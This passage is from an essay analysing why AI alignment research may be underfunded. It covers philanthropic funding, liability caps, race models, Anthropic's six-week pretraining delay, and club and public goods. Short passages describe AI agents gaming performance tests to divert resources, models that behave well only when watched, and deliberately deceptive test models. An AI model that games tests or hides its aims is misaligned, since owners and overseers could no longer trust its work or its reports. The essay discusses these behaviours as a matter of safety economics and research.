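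Nearly three quarters of the 2025 total came from Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. If they stopped giving, philanthropic funding for the field could fall by more than half. The OpenAI Foundation has a different weakness as a funder. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so its wealth depends on the success of a company that builds frontier models.

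*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the world to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. That is an average of $1.4 trillion a year, or about $780 for every philanthropic dollar expected in 2026. This ratio is weak evidence of underinvestment, because adequate protection can cost much less than the thing it protects, as a smoke alarm costs much less than a house. Whether research is underfunded depends on how much good the next dollar would do. Jones's benchmark for total spending ranges from nothing to a large share of GDP, depending on the risk.

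### Figures that no developer publishes

Most of the uncertainty is about companies. No leading developer publishes:

- its yearly spending on alignment research in dollars, on any definition
- a regular count of staff that separates alignment from other safety work
- a regular figure for alignment's share of computing power, with a stated definition and an outside check

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing power five large developers use for research and how much they use for running their models. Only the companies have the records needed to separate alignment research from the rest of the research total.

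On the broad definition, global spending in 2026 is probably more than $2 billion, given $1.8 billion of expected philanthropy and at least a few hundred million dollars inside the companies. It could easily be several times that if developers devote close to 6% of their research computing to safety. On the narrow definition, there is no reliable figure, and even the order of magnitude is a guess.

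### What researchers think

People who want to show a shortfall without these figures often cite expert opinion. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Jones uses, about 70% said safety research should be a higher priority.

The result deserves some weight because most of the respondents worked outside safety research and had published at leading AI conferences, and many would have been competing with safety researchers for the same money.

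But the question didn't name an amount or ask what society should give up in exchange, so respondents could say yes without weighing safety against other spending. Most people will say that cancer research or road repair deserves more money, and a budget can't cover every such request. A researcher might also want safety to have higher priority because good ideas or trained people are scarce, in which case more money might not help much. The answers are three years old, and philanthropic funding has risen a great deal since then. Most of the respondents also knew no more about the companies' alignment budgets than anyone else.

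## Tracing who bears the cost when a company is the developer

Market incentives can explain low spending on alignment research only if a profit-seeking company would turn down safety measures whose benefits to society exceed their cost. Economists have offered two reasons to expect this. A company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it does, and a company that slows down for safety may fall behind a rival.

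### A company cannot lose more than it has

Suppose a company worth $800 billion has built a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. A $2 billion safety measure would halve that chance. This would cut the expected damage from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, so the measure is worth $2.5 billion to society.

The company can't pay $5 trillion, though. It would go bankrupt and its owners would lose their $800 billion. The measure is therefore worth only $0.4 billion to them (0.0005 × $800 billion), so they don't buy it. They would also turn down any measure with the same effect that cost between $0.4 billion and $2.5 billion, although society would gain from each one.

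Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, used the same two sums in spring 2026. In a passage quoted in Baker's *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (2026), he described a hypothetical cyberattack in which someone uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage. He concluded that a company has little incentive to prevent such a disaster if prevention costs money today. His essay *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026) makes the general point that neither markets nor lawsuits deal well with catastrophic risks. This concession carries some weight because much of the essay warns against giving the state too much control over AI. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

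Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it would owe. The threat of a lawsuit gives such a company no reason to prevent harm beyond what its assets could cover. An article in Lawfare gives two disasters for scale. A company worth $800 billion could pay for six disasters the size of Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, but only 5% of what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States, which was about $16 trillion.

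Once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out. A measure might turn the $5 trillion accident into a $1 trillion accident without making it any less likely. If the odds of the accident are 1 in 1,000, the measure is worth $4 billion to society but nothing to the company's owners, who lose everything either way.

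How much a company would pay also depends on its size. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), so the original measure would be worth $480 million to them. A start-up worth $5 billion with an equally dangerous model would pay only $2.5 million for it. A company would have to be worth $4 trillion to pay the full $2 billion.

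All of these sums depend on a court making the company pay. If a hacker did the damage, the court might blame the hacker instead, and the company's expected loss would be smaller. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents that a company can afford, because a company that expects to pay in full for a $50 billion accident has the right incentive to prevent it.

How much the cap reduces safety spending depends on how quickly the returns to that spending diminish. Baker works through a case in which the $5 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and his figures imply that every $20 million of safety spending cuts that chance tenfold. Spending $35 million would be best for society. Baker finds that the company would spend $13 million, assuming that its loss stops at $400 billion because a payment of that size would bankrupt it. But shareholders in a bankrupt company lose the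 whole $800 billion, and correcting for this raises the company's spending to about $19 million.

A company that bears 16% of the loss spends 55% of what it should, because the first few million reduce the risk so much that even a partial stake justifies them. But the remaining risk is still six times as high as it should be.

### What rivals add

The example so far has only one company. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model, which works like this:

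1. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and some maximum. This is how fast it could go if it took no precautions.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins.
3. The chance that the winner's AI does *not* cause a disaster is equal to the winner's s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
4. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

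Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than 0.3, which gives it an average score of almost 0.3. Letting the leader win would give it an average of only (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1, so it overtakes.

To stay in front, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.25, the point at which overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the follower. The follower could win only by cutting its safety to 0.05, which would give it an average score of 0.05, the same as it gets by letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.25). The leader therefore wins, and the chance of disaster is 75%.

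In general, with Δ for the size of the lead,

chance of disaster = 1 − Δ/e

as long as the lead is smaller than the enmity. If it is larger, the leader can afford full safety. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would cut the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%, and so would halving the enmity. Neither team wants a disaster at any point in this.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and, more surprisingly, extra information can raise the danger. One case in their model has two teams with enmity of 0.8 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, the chance of disaster is about 38%. If both teams know both capabilities, it is 59%, because teams in a close race know that it is close. Adding a third team when no team knows any capability raises the chance from 38% to 58%.

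There is some experimental evidence for this kind of behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what their opponent had done earlier, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Differences in risk appetite alone did not explain the pattern. People playing a laboratory game have much less at stake than the head of an AI company, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular estimate of its size.

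*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, also describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. But companies have an obvious motive to blame competition for their own choices.

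*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, treats the race as a problem that companies might be able to solve. It argues that each company may do better by cutting corners, even though all of them would do better if none did. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, lose little when a rival cuts corners, and gain little by cutting corners themselves. It also helps if they all gain a lot when everyone is cautious and all lose a lot when everyone is reckless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman take enmity as given, whereas Askell and her coauthors think companies and governments can change the payoffs.

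Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) find that competition can make the race to artificial general intelligence less safe, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe*. In their model, when more companies divide the same total resources, a larger share goes into speed, so the danger grows even without additional money or computing power.

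### How much of the race comes from the prize

A company racing to develop AI ignores some of the harm it does to others, and it also chases a prize that only one company can win. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the two. He uses the same 18-month stretch of AI development as in his other papers, now with three laboratories. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the commercial value of all three. A laboratory that gets through the stretch sooner has a better chance of market leadership.

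| How the laboratories choose their speed | Computing power for capability research | Months to get through | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each races for the prize | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each races, but counts all the harm its research does to the other two | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Each decides alone, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

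Removing either force slows the race enormously, so full speed requires both. Gan's averaged estimate is that the prize explains about 65% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These shares aren't measurements of real companies. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, then set the prize's strength to produce that split. A weaker prize would have made the race slower.

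The common rule in the last row is best for the three laboratories' own commercial value, and the calculation excludes the public's losses. Even the laboratories' shareholders, if they could act together, would want a much slower race than the one they are in. Competition would therefore be a problem even if every company could pay for all the damage it did to outsiders.

Gan's model also gives a reason to doubt that a bigger alignment budget would be enough. If every laboratory had to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, capability research would also rise, from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. This happens because a laboratory can gain more by hurrying when each step is safer. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the same safety spending came with a common rule on speed.

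### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the race would continue no matter how bad the possible disaster is. His model follows two players through time as the value of the technology changes, but a simpler version shows the main step of the argument.

Whoever deploys first wins a prize V, unless the AI brings ruin. The chance of ruin is p, and ruin costs each player D. Deploying first is worth (1 − p)V − pD. A player who stands aside while the rival deploys gets no prize and suffers the same ruin with the same probability, which is worth −pD. The advantage of deploying first is the difference between the two:

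[(1 − p)V − pD] − [−pD] = (1 − p)V

The damage from ruin, D, cancels out, so each player prefers to go first whether ruin would cost a billion dollars or kill everyone, even if going first has a negative expected value. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It grows as D grows, because a larger D means more deployments have an expected loss but doesn't deter players from any of them.

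Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint *is* stable once the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. In that model, players decide before the race starts, when one side's restraint can still depend on the other's, whereas Tan's players are already racing and assume their rival will continue.

The cancellation works only if standing aside does nothing to lower the chance of ruin. Suppose it lowers the chance from p to q. Racing is then the better choice only if

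(1 − p)V > (p − q)D

If the prize is $1 trillion and restraint lowers the risk of disaster from 10% to 9%, a player with more than $90 trillion to lose should hold back. No company has that much to lose. A company worth $800 billion would race, because restraint would reduce its expected loss by only $8 billion, while the expected prize is $900 billion. But if a life is worth $10 million, the same one-point reduction is worth about $34 trillion to Americans alone, so a company that had to count their losses too would hold back.

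Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. That assumption may fit a contest between countries for military dominance, but it fits the present AI market less well, because several companies sell similar models at the same time. A company that expects to profit well in second place has less reason to gamble.

### If everyone dies, so do the developers

Human extinction caused by AI would also kill the people who run AI companies. Pigou's factory owner could move upwind of his own smoke, but they could not escape an extinction, and limited liability would not protect their lives. On this reasoning, the harm from the worst outcome isn't really external, and developers should have a strong incentive to avoid it.

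This objection refutes the simplest version of the externality account, in which the developer bears none of the loss. It doesn't apply to a $5 trillion cyberattack, which the developers would survive. For extinction, the objection's strength depends on how much of the loss developers bear, how likely they think extinction is, and whether they expect their own restraint to prevent it.

If the 1 in 1,000 risk in the earlier example is human extinction, the $2 billion measure that halves it lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.05 percentage points. A chief executive who owns 2% of the company pays $40 million of the cost through a lower share price. At $10 million a life, the reduction in the executive's own risk is worth $5,000. Very rich people would pay more for their own safety, but even at $10 billion a life the reduction is worth only $5 million, so the measure still looks like a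 bad deal for the executive. For 340 million Americans, at $10 million a life, it is worth $1.7 trillion.

The executive has one life to lose, the same as a bus driver, but has far more to gain from winning the race. Concern for family and friends would raise the executive's figure somewhat. Concern for strangers could raise it enough to justify the measure, but the motive would then be altruism rather than self-preservation. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a microeconomics teacher, argues that even people who normally trust markets should worry about where markets are leading if they believe that smarter-than-human AI carries a significant risk of extinction.

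The calculation changes if the executive believes the risk is high. If they think the chance of extinction is 10%, halving it removes 5 percentage points of personal risk. At $10 billion a life, that reduction is worth $500 million, far more than the $40 million it costs.

Some people inside the companies do hold such beliefs. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. It also reports that a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10%. But if the most worried people leave or never join, people who worry less will make the decisions.

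An executive who is frightened of advanced AI may still decide to keep building it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explains why. Suppose you think things have an 80% chance of going well if your company builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then double the risk of disaster, from 20% to 40%. This reasoning is sound if the estimates are right. But if two companies each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong, and both keep building.

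In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power devoted to capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Gan reads this as showing how little one company can do, and the effect is small compared with that of a common rule. But cutting the risk by 18 percentage points matters a great deal to anyone who would expect to die in the catastrophe. An executive who believed these figures and wanted to live would have a strong selfish reason to slow down alone. The laboratories in Gan's analysis lack that reason because they count a catastrophe only as the loss of their commercial value.

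Whether one company's restraint is futile depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from whichever system is deployed first, and a rival will deploy one just as dangerous at about the same time, one company's restraint does almost nothing to reduce it. If each company's systems add a danger of their own, as in Gan's model, everyone is safer with one fewer company in the race. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Executives who say that stopping alone would be pointless are relying on the first assumption.

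### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next system without waiting for its rivals to slow down. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that CEO Dario Amodei announced it on 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

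No law required the delay. Amodei said it was costly because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the cost.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Neither commenter had inside information. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Amodei announced several other things in the same essay.

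The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgments Gan used, estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic postponed one training run and didn't stop its other research.

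A less dramatic promise in the same essay may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build stronger ones. Lifland's group expects that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

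The estimate of two to three days measures time, not safety. It could greatly understate the value of the delay if Anthropic's staff used the six weeks to fix a serious flaw in how they train the model, but nobody outside the company can tell yet whether they did.

The estimate does matter for judging how much the company sacrificed. In Gan's model, a laboratory loses about 3.4% of its expected value if it finishes six weeks behind two level rivals, and about 0.2% if it finishes two and a half days behind. At Anthropic's June valuation, those losses would be $33 billion and $2 billion. The model is only illustrative, and sales lost while customers wait for a new product would add to the losses. Still, a delay that barely sets a company back against its rivals can't reduce its expected gain from the race by much.

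The externality account can explain much of this, since it implies that companies will spend on safety only as far as it benefits them. Stolen weights would give a company's most valuable asset to its rivals, so better security partly pays for itself. Caution can also attract staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took more interest in the practice after a few candidates told them it had influenced their choice, which he calls a race to the top.

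The account also fits Amodei's opposition to a pause. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and he asks for legislation that would bind every company. Earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce it. A company that wants everyone to slow down but won't go far alone is behaving as the race models predict.

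The account is weaker if Anthropic lost more from the delay than it gained, because the explanation then has to include what the people in charge value or fear, which a theory of profit leaves out. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing despite near-term losses, but adds that at other times it doesn't. He also objects that the race to the top requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence too, which encourages others to do the same. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a company in the lead has more influence but also accelerates the field.

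Defenders of the externality account should not attribute every good deed to reputation, because then no conduct could ever count against the account. A delay of many months that let a rival take the lead and cost shareholders heavily would count against it. A six-week delay with an estimated effect of two to three days refutes the claim that companies never slow down voluntarily, but it is compatible with the claim that they slow down far less than the risk would justify. Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone the training run further if it needs to. If a rival releases a stronger model before the work is finished, delaying further will be harder than delaying for the first six weeks.

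## Sorting alignment work by who has a reason to fund it

A company whose chatbot invents a refund policy can lose customers, so it has a good reason to pay for research on made-up answers. It has much less reason to pay for a test that reveals whether a future model is hiding its aims, because few customers would notice the difference and every rival could use the test once the company published it. Both projects are alignment research, but only the test is close to a public good.

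How much a company will pay for alignment work depends on how much of the benefit reaches its own customers and whether it can prevent people who don't pay from benefiting.

| Kind of work | Who benefits | Who has a reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, avoiding embarrassing errors | The developer's own customers | The developer |
| Libraries of known attacks and near misses, open to members only | Every developer that joins | The members together |
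| Published methods, tests for hidden failures, negative results, research on future systems | Everyone | Governments and donors, and companies in part |

Economists call a members-only library a club good because one member's use doesn't reduce what is available to the others, but the library can exclude anyone who hasn't paid. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as examples. Negative results are harder to sell this way. A report that a promising method failed can save other researchers a year of work, but few people would pay for it before knowing what it contained.

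A project can also move between rows. A test for hidden aims that club members keep to themselves is a club good, but it becomes a public good once someone publishes it. Training on human feedback moved into the top row once it became standard practice, though laboratories also have a reason to keep commercially valuable techniques secret.

Companies fund much of the work in the top row because it helps them compete. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of false answers, which discourage banks and other cautious customers from adopting AI, so a company that eliminated them would have a large advantage. Preventing a rare catastrophe doesn't reliably give a company that kind of advantage. Start-ups that are losing money have even less reason to work on it, because missing next year's revenue target is a more immediate threat than a disaster that may never happen.

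### What companies have published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Fifty of them were about learning from human feedback or about interpretability. The study also considered what a company would gain from each kind of work. These are six of its eleven areas:

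| Area | Papers | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | More helpful and less offensive chatbots |
| Honesty | 3 | Fewer false answers, and new markets such as medical diagnosis |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Easier compliance with privacy law, but no more useful a model |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Little, as long as existing methods keep improving |
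| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Little, and possibly bad publicity |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Agents that cooperate better, but little blame if they don't |

Researchers deliberately create misaligned models to test safety techniques, much as medical researchers use laboratory mice to test treatments. For example, they train a model to deceive and then check whether safety techniques stop the deception. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company might avoid this work because convincing evidence of danger could lead to new regulation. Such evidence could also help people who sue the company, since a court is more likely to find a developer negligent if the developer knew about the danger. Legal liability, which is meant to make companies more careful, therefore gives them a reason to avoid this research.

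The study predicted that companies would keep neglecting the last three areas in the table. That now looks too pessimistic for deliberately misaligned models, because Anthropic has since published several studies on them. The prediction was based only on corporate incentives and left out what founders and employees care about, which may be why it was wrong.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of spending. Honesty has obvious commercial value but accounts for only three papers. Companies may be doing much more work on it without publishing the results.

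### Five laboratories and a $300 million project

Suppose five laboratories could each gain $100 million from a safety project that costs $300 million. No laboratory would pay for it alone, because it would lose $200 million. Together they would gain $500 million, so the project is worth doing. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens when some or all of them split the cost.

| Laboratories that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer if the results are public |
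|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | −200 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | −50 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | – |

If only members can see the results, a laboratory that stays out gets nothing, so all five would rather join and gain $40 million each. A consortium can therefore pay for the project without help from the state.

Publishing the results makes the consortium harder to form. If four laboratories are willing to pay, the fifth gains $100 million by staying out and only $40 million by joining. The other four might go ahead anyway, since each would still gain $25 million. But every laboratory would prefer to stay out while the others pay, and if two do, the remaining three gain nothing by going ahead.

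The five laboratories could agree to start only if everyone signs. A laboratory that refused would then lose its $40 million gain. However, it might not believe that the other four would refuse to start, because they would still be better off going ahead without it.

The $100 million also has to be a gain that each laboratory keeps when its rivals have the method too. Protection from an industry-wide scandal would count, but an advantage over competitors would not, because it disappears once everyone has the method. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares such a scandal to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, because a similar accident in AI could damage the reputation of the whole industry, including companies that had nothing to do with it.

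Several groups have proposed cooperation of this sort. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests joint safety research as one way to avoid a race to the bottom. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, points to "areas of mutual interest", where developers would gain by sharing what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum already serves as an industry body for cooperation on safety. Delaney and colleagues mention antitrust law and reluctance to discuss trade secrets as obstacles to joint work.

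Even a perfect consortium would count only the benefits to its members. If the project cost $600 million and was worth $10 billion to the public, the five laboratories would turn it down, because together they would gain only $500 million.

### When one laboratory gains enough to pay alone

Now suppose one of the five would gain $350 million from the original project, perhaps because it has the most customers. It would pay the whole $300 million and still gain $50 million overall. The other four would each gain $100 million without paying anything. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group like this "privileged", because at least one member gains enough from the public good to pay for it alone.

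A privileged group can still provide too little. Suppose extending the project would cost another $200 million and be worth $150 million to the large laboratory and $50 million to each of the other four. The extension is worth $350 million to the five laboratories together, but the large laboratory would lose $50 million by paying for it alone, so it stops after the original project.

The more of the market one company has, the more likely it is to gain enough from shared research to pay for it. Market concentration could therefore reduce free riding among developers, but it wouldn't make the dominant company consider the benefits to the public. Blomquist and colleagues also apply Olson's idea to states, and suggest that a great power might, for its own reasons, set safety standards that also protect other countries.

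### Who pays in a chain of suppliers

Most companies that sell AI products don't build the underlying model. The product firms in Tsoy's model, for example, might be competing travel agencies that use one provider's language model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays the fine or loses business. The provider isn't directly liable. Decisions happen in this order:

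1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. It bargains with each product firm over the price of access.
3. Each product firm decides how much extra safety training to do for its own product.
4. The product firms decide how much to sell.

A product firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. If five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that 57 cents of every extra dollar a firm earns this way comes out of its rivals' profits, so the industry as a whole gains only 43 cents. Because each firm cares about the whole dollar, it invests more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits.

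That can still be less than is best for everyone in the market, because customers also benefit when costs fall. With their gains included, the same improvement is worth about $1.07, so five firms invest slightly too little, while eight or more would invest too much. This calculation leaves out any harm to customers that the firms don't pay for.

The provider has the opposite problem, because it pays for its safety training before it bargains over prices. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $12 million and save five product firms $4 million each. If bargaining gives the provider half of the savings, it gets back $10 million and loses $2 million. It therefore skips the training, even though the training would have left the provider and the firms $8 million better off in total. The firms would have been willing to contribute, but separate bargaining over access fees gives them no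 way to do so.

In the model, product firms can make up for the provider's low investment with their own training. While they do, the products are no less safe, but money is wasted because each firm pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. With enough product firms, the provider's share of the savings becomes so large that it does all the training itself, much like the large laboratory in Olson's privileged group.

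These results apply to work that customers pay for. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as a company collects more training data. A company can learn from many bad answers about cancelled bookings and improve its system, but it may not get the chance to do so after a catastrophe.

### When AI agents divert resources

The model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also shows how market prices affect the amount that AI agents divert. An agent values its firm's profit, but it also values a high score on a task the owner never wanted, such as passing performance tests without delivering working software. It diverts computing capacity to that task until the last unit is worth the same to it in either use:

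m × (extra profit from useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Here b is the capacity it diverts, ψ is how much it values the score, and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion becomes less attractive. The term m is the share of profit the firm expects to keep, given the chance of a disaster that hits every firm. That chance is 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is the total capacity agents divert and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is.

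Market prices partly restrain the agents. When agents divert capacity, firms produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which draws some capacity back. A higher risk of disaster makes diversion more attractive, because firms expect to keep less of their profit while the agent's score is worth as much to it as before.

An economy can therefore reach very different outcomes from the same starting conditions. In Pinter's illustration, agents might divert 3% of capacity or 87%. The formula puts the chance of disaster at about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second, and a disaster destroys 99% of output. He chose these numbers to show what is possible. When he asked four language models for plausible values, their central answers implied that agents would divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the chance of disaster would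 be 0.1% to 1.3%. Guesses by language models are weak evidence, but they show that his model doesn't always predict a high chance of disaster.

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. They may buy too much of it, even though some of the benefit goes to other firms. Each owner expects to profit from better-behaved AI at current wages, but when every firm verifies more, production expands and wages rise. This makes useful AI work less profitable and encourages some diversion again. A small cut in everyone's verification would make people better off if there were no risk of a shared disaster, but with that risk, the effect depends on how much verification reduces it.

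The result is clearer when firms pay for verification by spending less on AI capacity. If all firms shift a little money this way, useful output stays about the same, because better-behaved agents make up for the smaller capacity. Less diversion also lowers the risk of disaster, so people are better off. In this model, the problem is the balance between building AI and checking it, and simply adding to the safety budget may not help.

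But in Pinter's model, firms can already buy verification. He assumes that owners know what their agents want and that paying for more checks reliably reduces cheating. If an AI system can hide its aims, somebody first has to invent a check that works, and Pinter's model doesn't include that research.

### Inventing a method and getting everyone to use it

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to public goods combine in different ways. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds a section of the sea wall, the lowest section determines how well everyone is protected. He called such a wall a weakest-link good. A best-shot good depends only on the most successful contribution, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

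Inventing an alignment method is close to a best-shot good, because one laboratory's success can help all the others. Suppose each of five laboratories could spend $25 million on an attempt with a 20% chance of success, and that a working method would be worth $100 million to each of them. If all five try and their attempts are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds.

| Attempt | Added chance of success | Worth to the laboratory making it | Worth to all five |
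|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | $20 million | $100 million |
| Second | 16% | $16 million | $80 million |
| Third | 13% | $13 million | $64 million |
| Fourth | 10% | $10 million | $51 million |
| Fifth | 8% | $8 million | $41 million |

Each attempt is worth more than its $25 million cost to the five laboratories combined, but less than that to the laboratory that would pay for it, so the laboratories make no attempts on their own. A funder who wanted a method would only need to pay for a few good attempts anywhere, and wouldn't have to persuade every laboratory to take part.

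Using the method safely is closer to a weakest-link good. Suppose four careful laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and a careless one has a 5% chance. The overall risk is about 5.4%. Halving the risk at all four careful laboratories lowers the overall risk only to 5.2%, while halving it at the careless one lowers the overall risk to 2.9%.

Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease control, where an outbreak in one country can threaten all the others. More spending at the most careful laboratories can do little about the risk from a careless one unless it adopts what they discover. It may refuse if the method is expensive or makes its models less capable. Research that makes safe methods cheaper is therefore valuable, but the careful laboratories may overlook this because they would have used the expensive version anyway.

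### Whether profit pays for alignment anyway

A common objection is that safety and capability are often the same thing. Customers do not want an AI agent that deletes the wrong files or lies about having finished a job. As they give agents longer and more important tasks, they will pay more for agents they can trust, so developers will fund alignment work because it is profitable.

The objection is right about a large part of the field. Blomquist and colleagues list reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems among the safety work that also tends to advance capabilities. Delaney and colleagues find no clear boundary between safety and capability research. Anyone who counts such work as a pure public good will underestimate how much of it companies fund.

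Companies' incentive to fund alignment work is much weaker for failures that customers can't see. A model that behaves well only when someone is watching could sell just as well as one that always behaves well, at least until something goes wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread widely, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source. Harms from hidden misalignment could have all three features.

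Customers also influence which methods companies choose. Suppose a company can fund one of two projects, each costing $10 million. One would add $20 million to sales and prevent $5 million of harm to the public. The other would add $5 million to sales and prevent $50 million of harm. The company picks the first, and can truthfully call it safety research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a critic named Dai, who argued in 2025 that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

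Some survey evidence suggests that the shortfall is concentrated in catastrophic risks. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones used, some respondents saw a description of safety research that included everyday problems such as biased decisions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that these respondents were about as likely as the others to want safety research to have a higher priority, but less likely to say "much" higher. This suggests that they thought everyday problems were less neglected than catastrophic risks.

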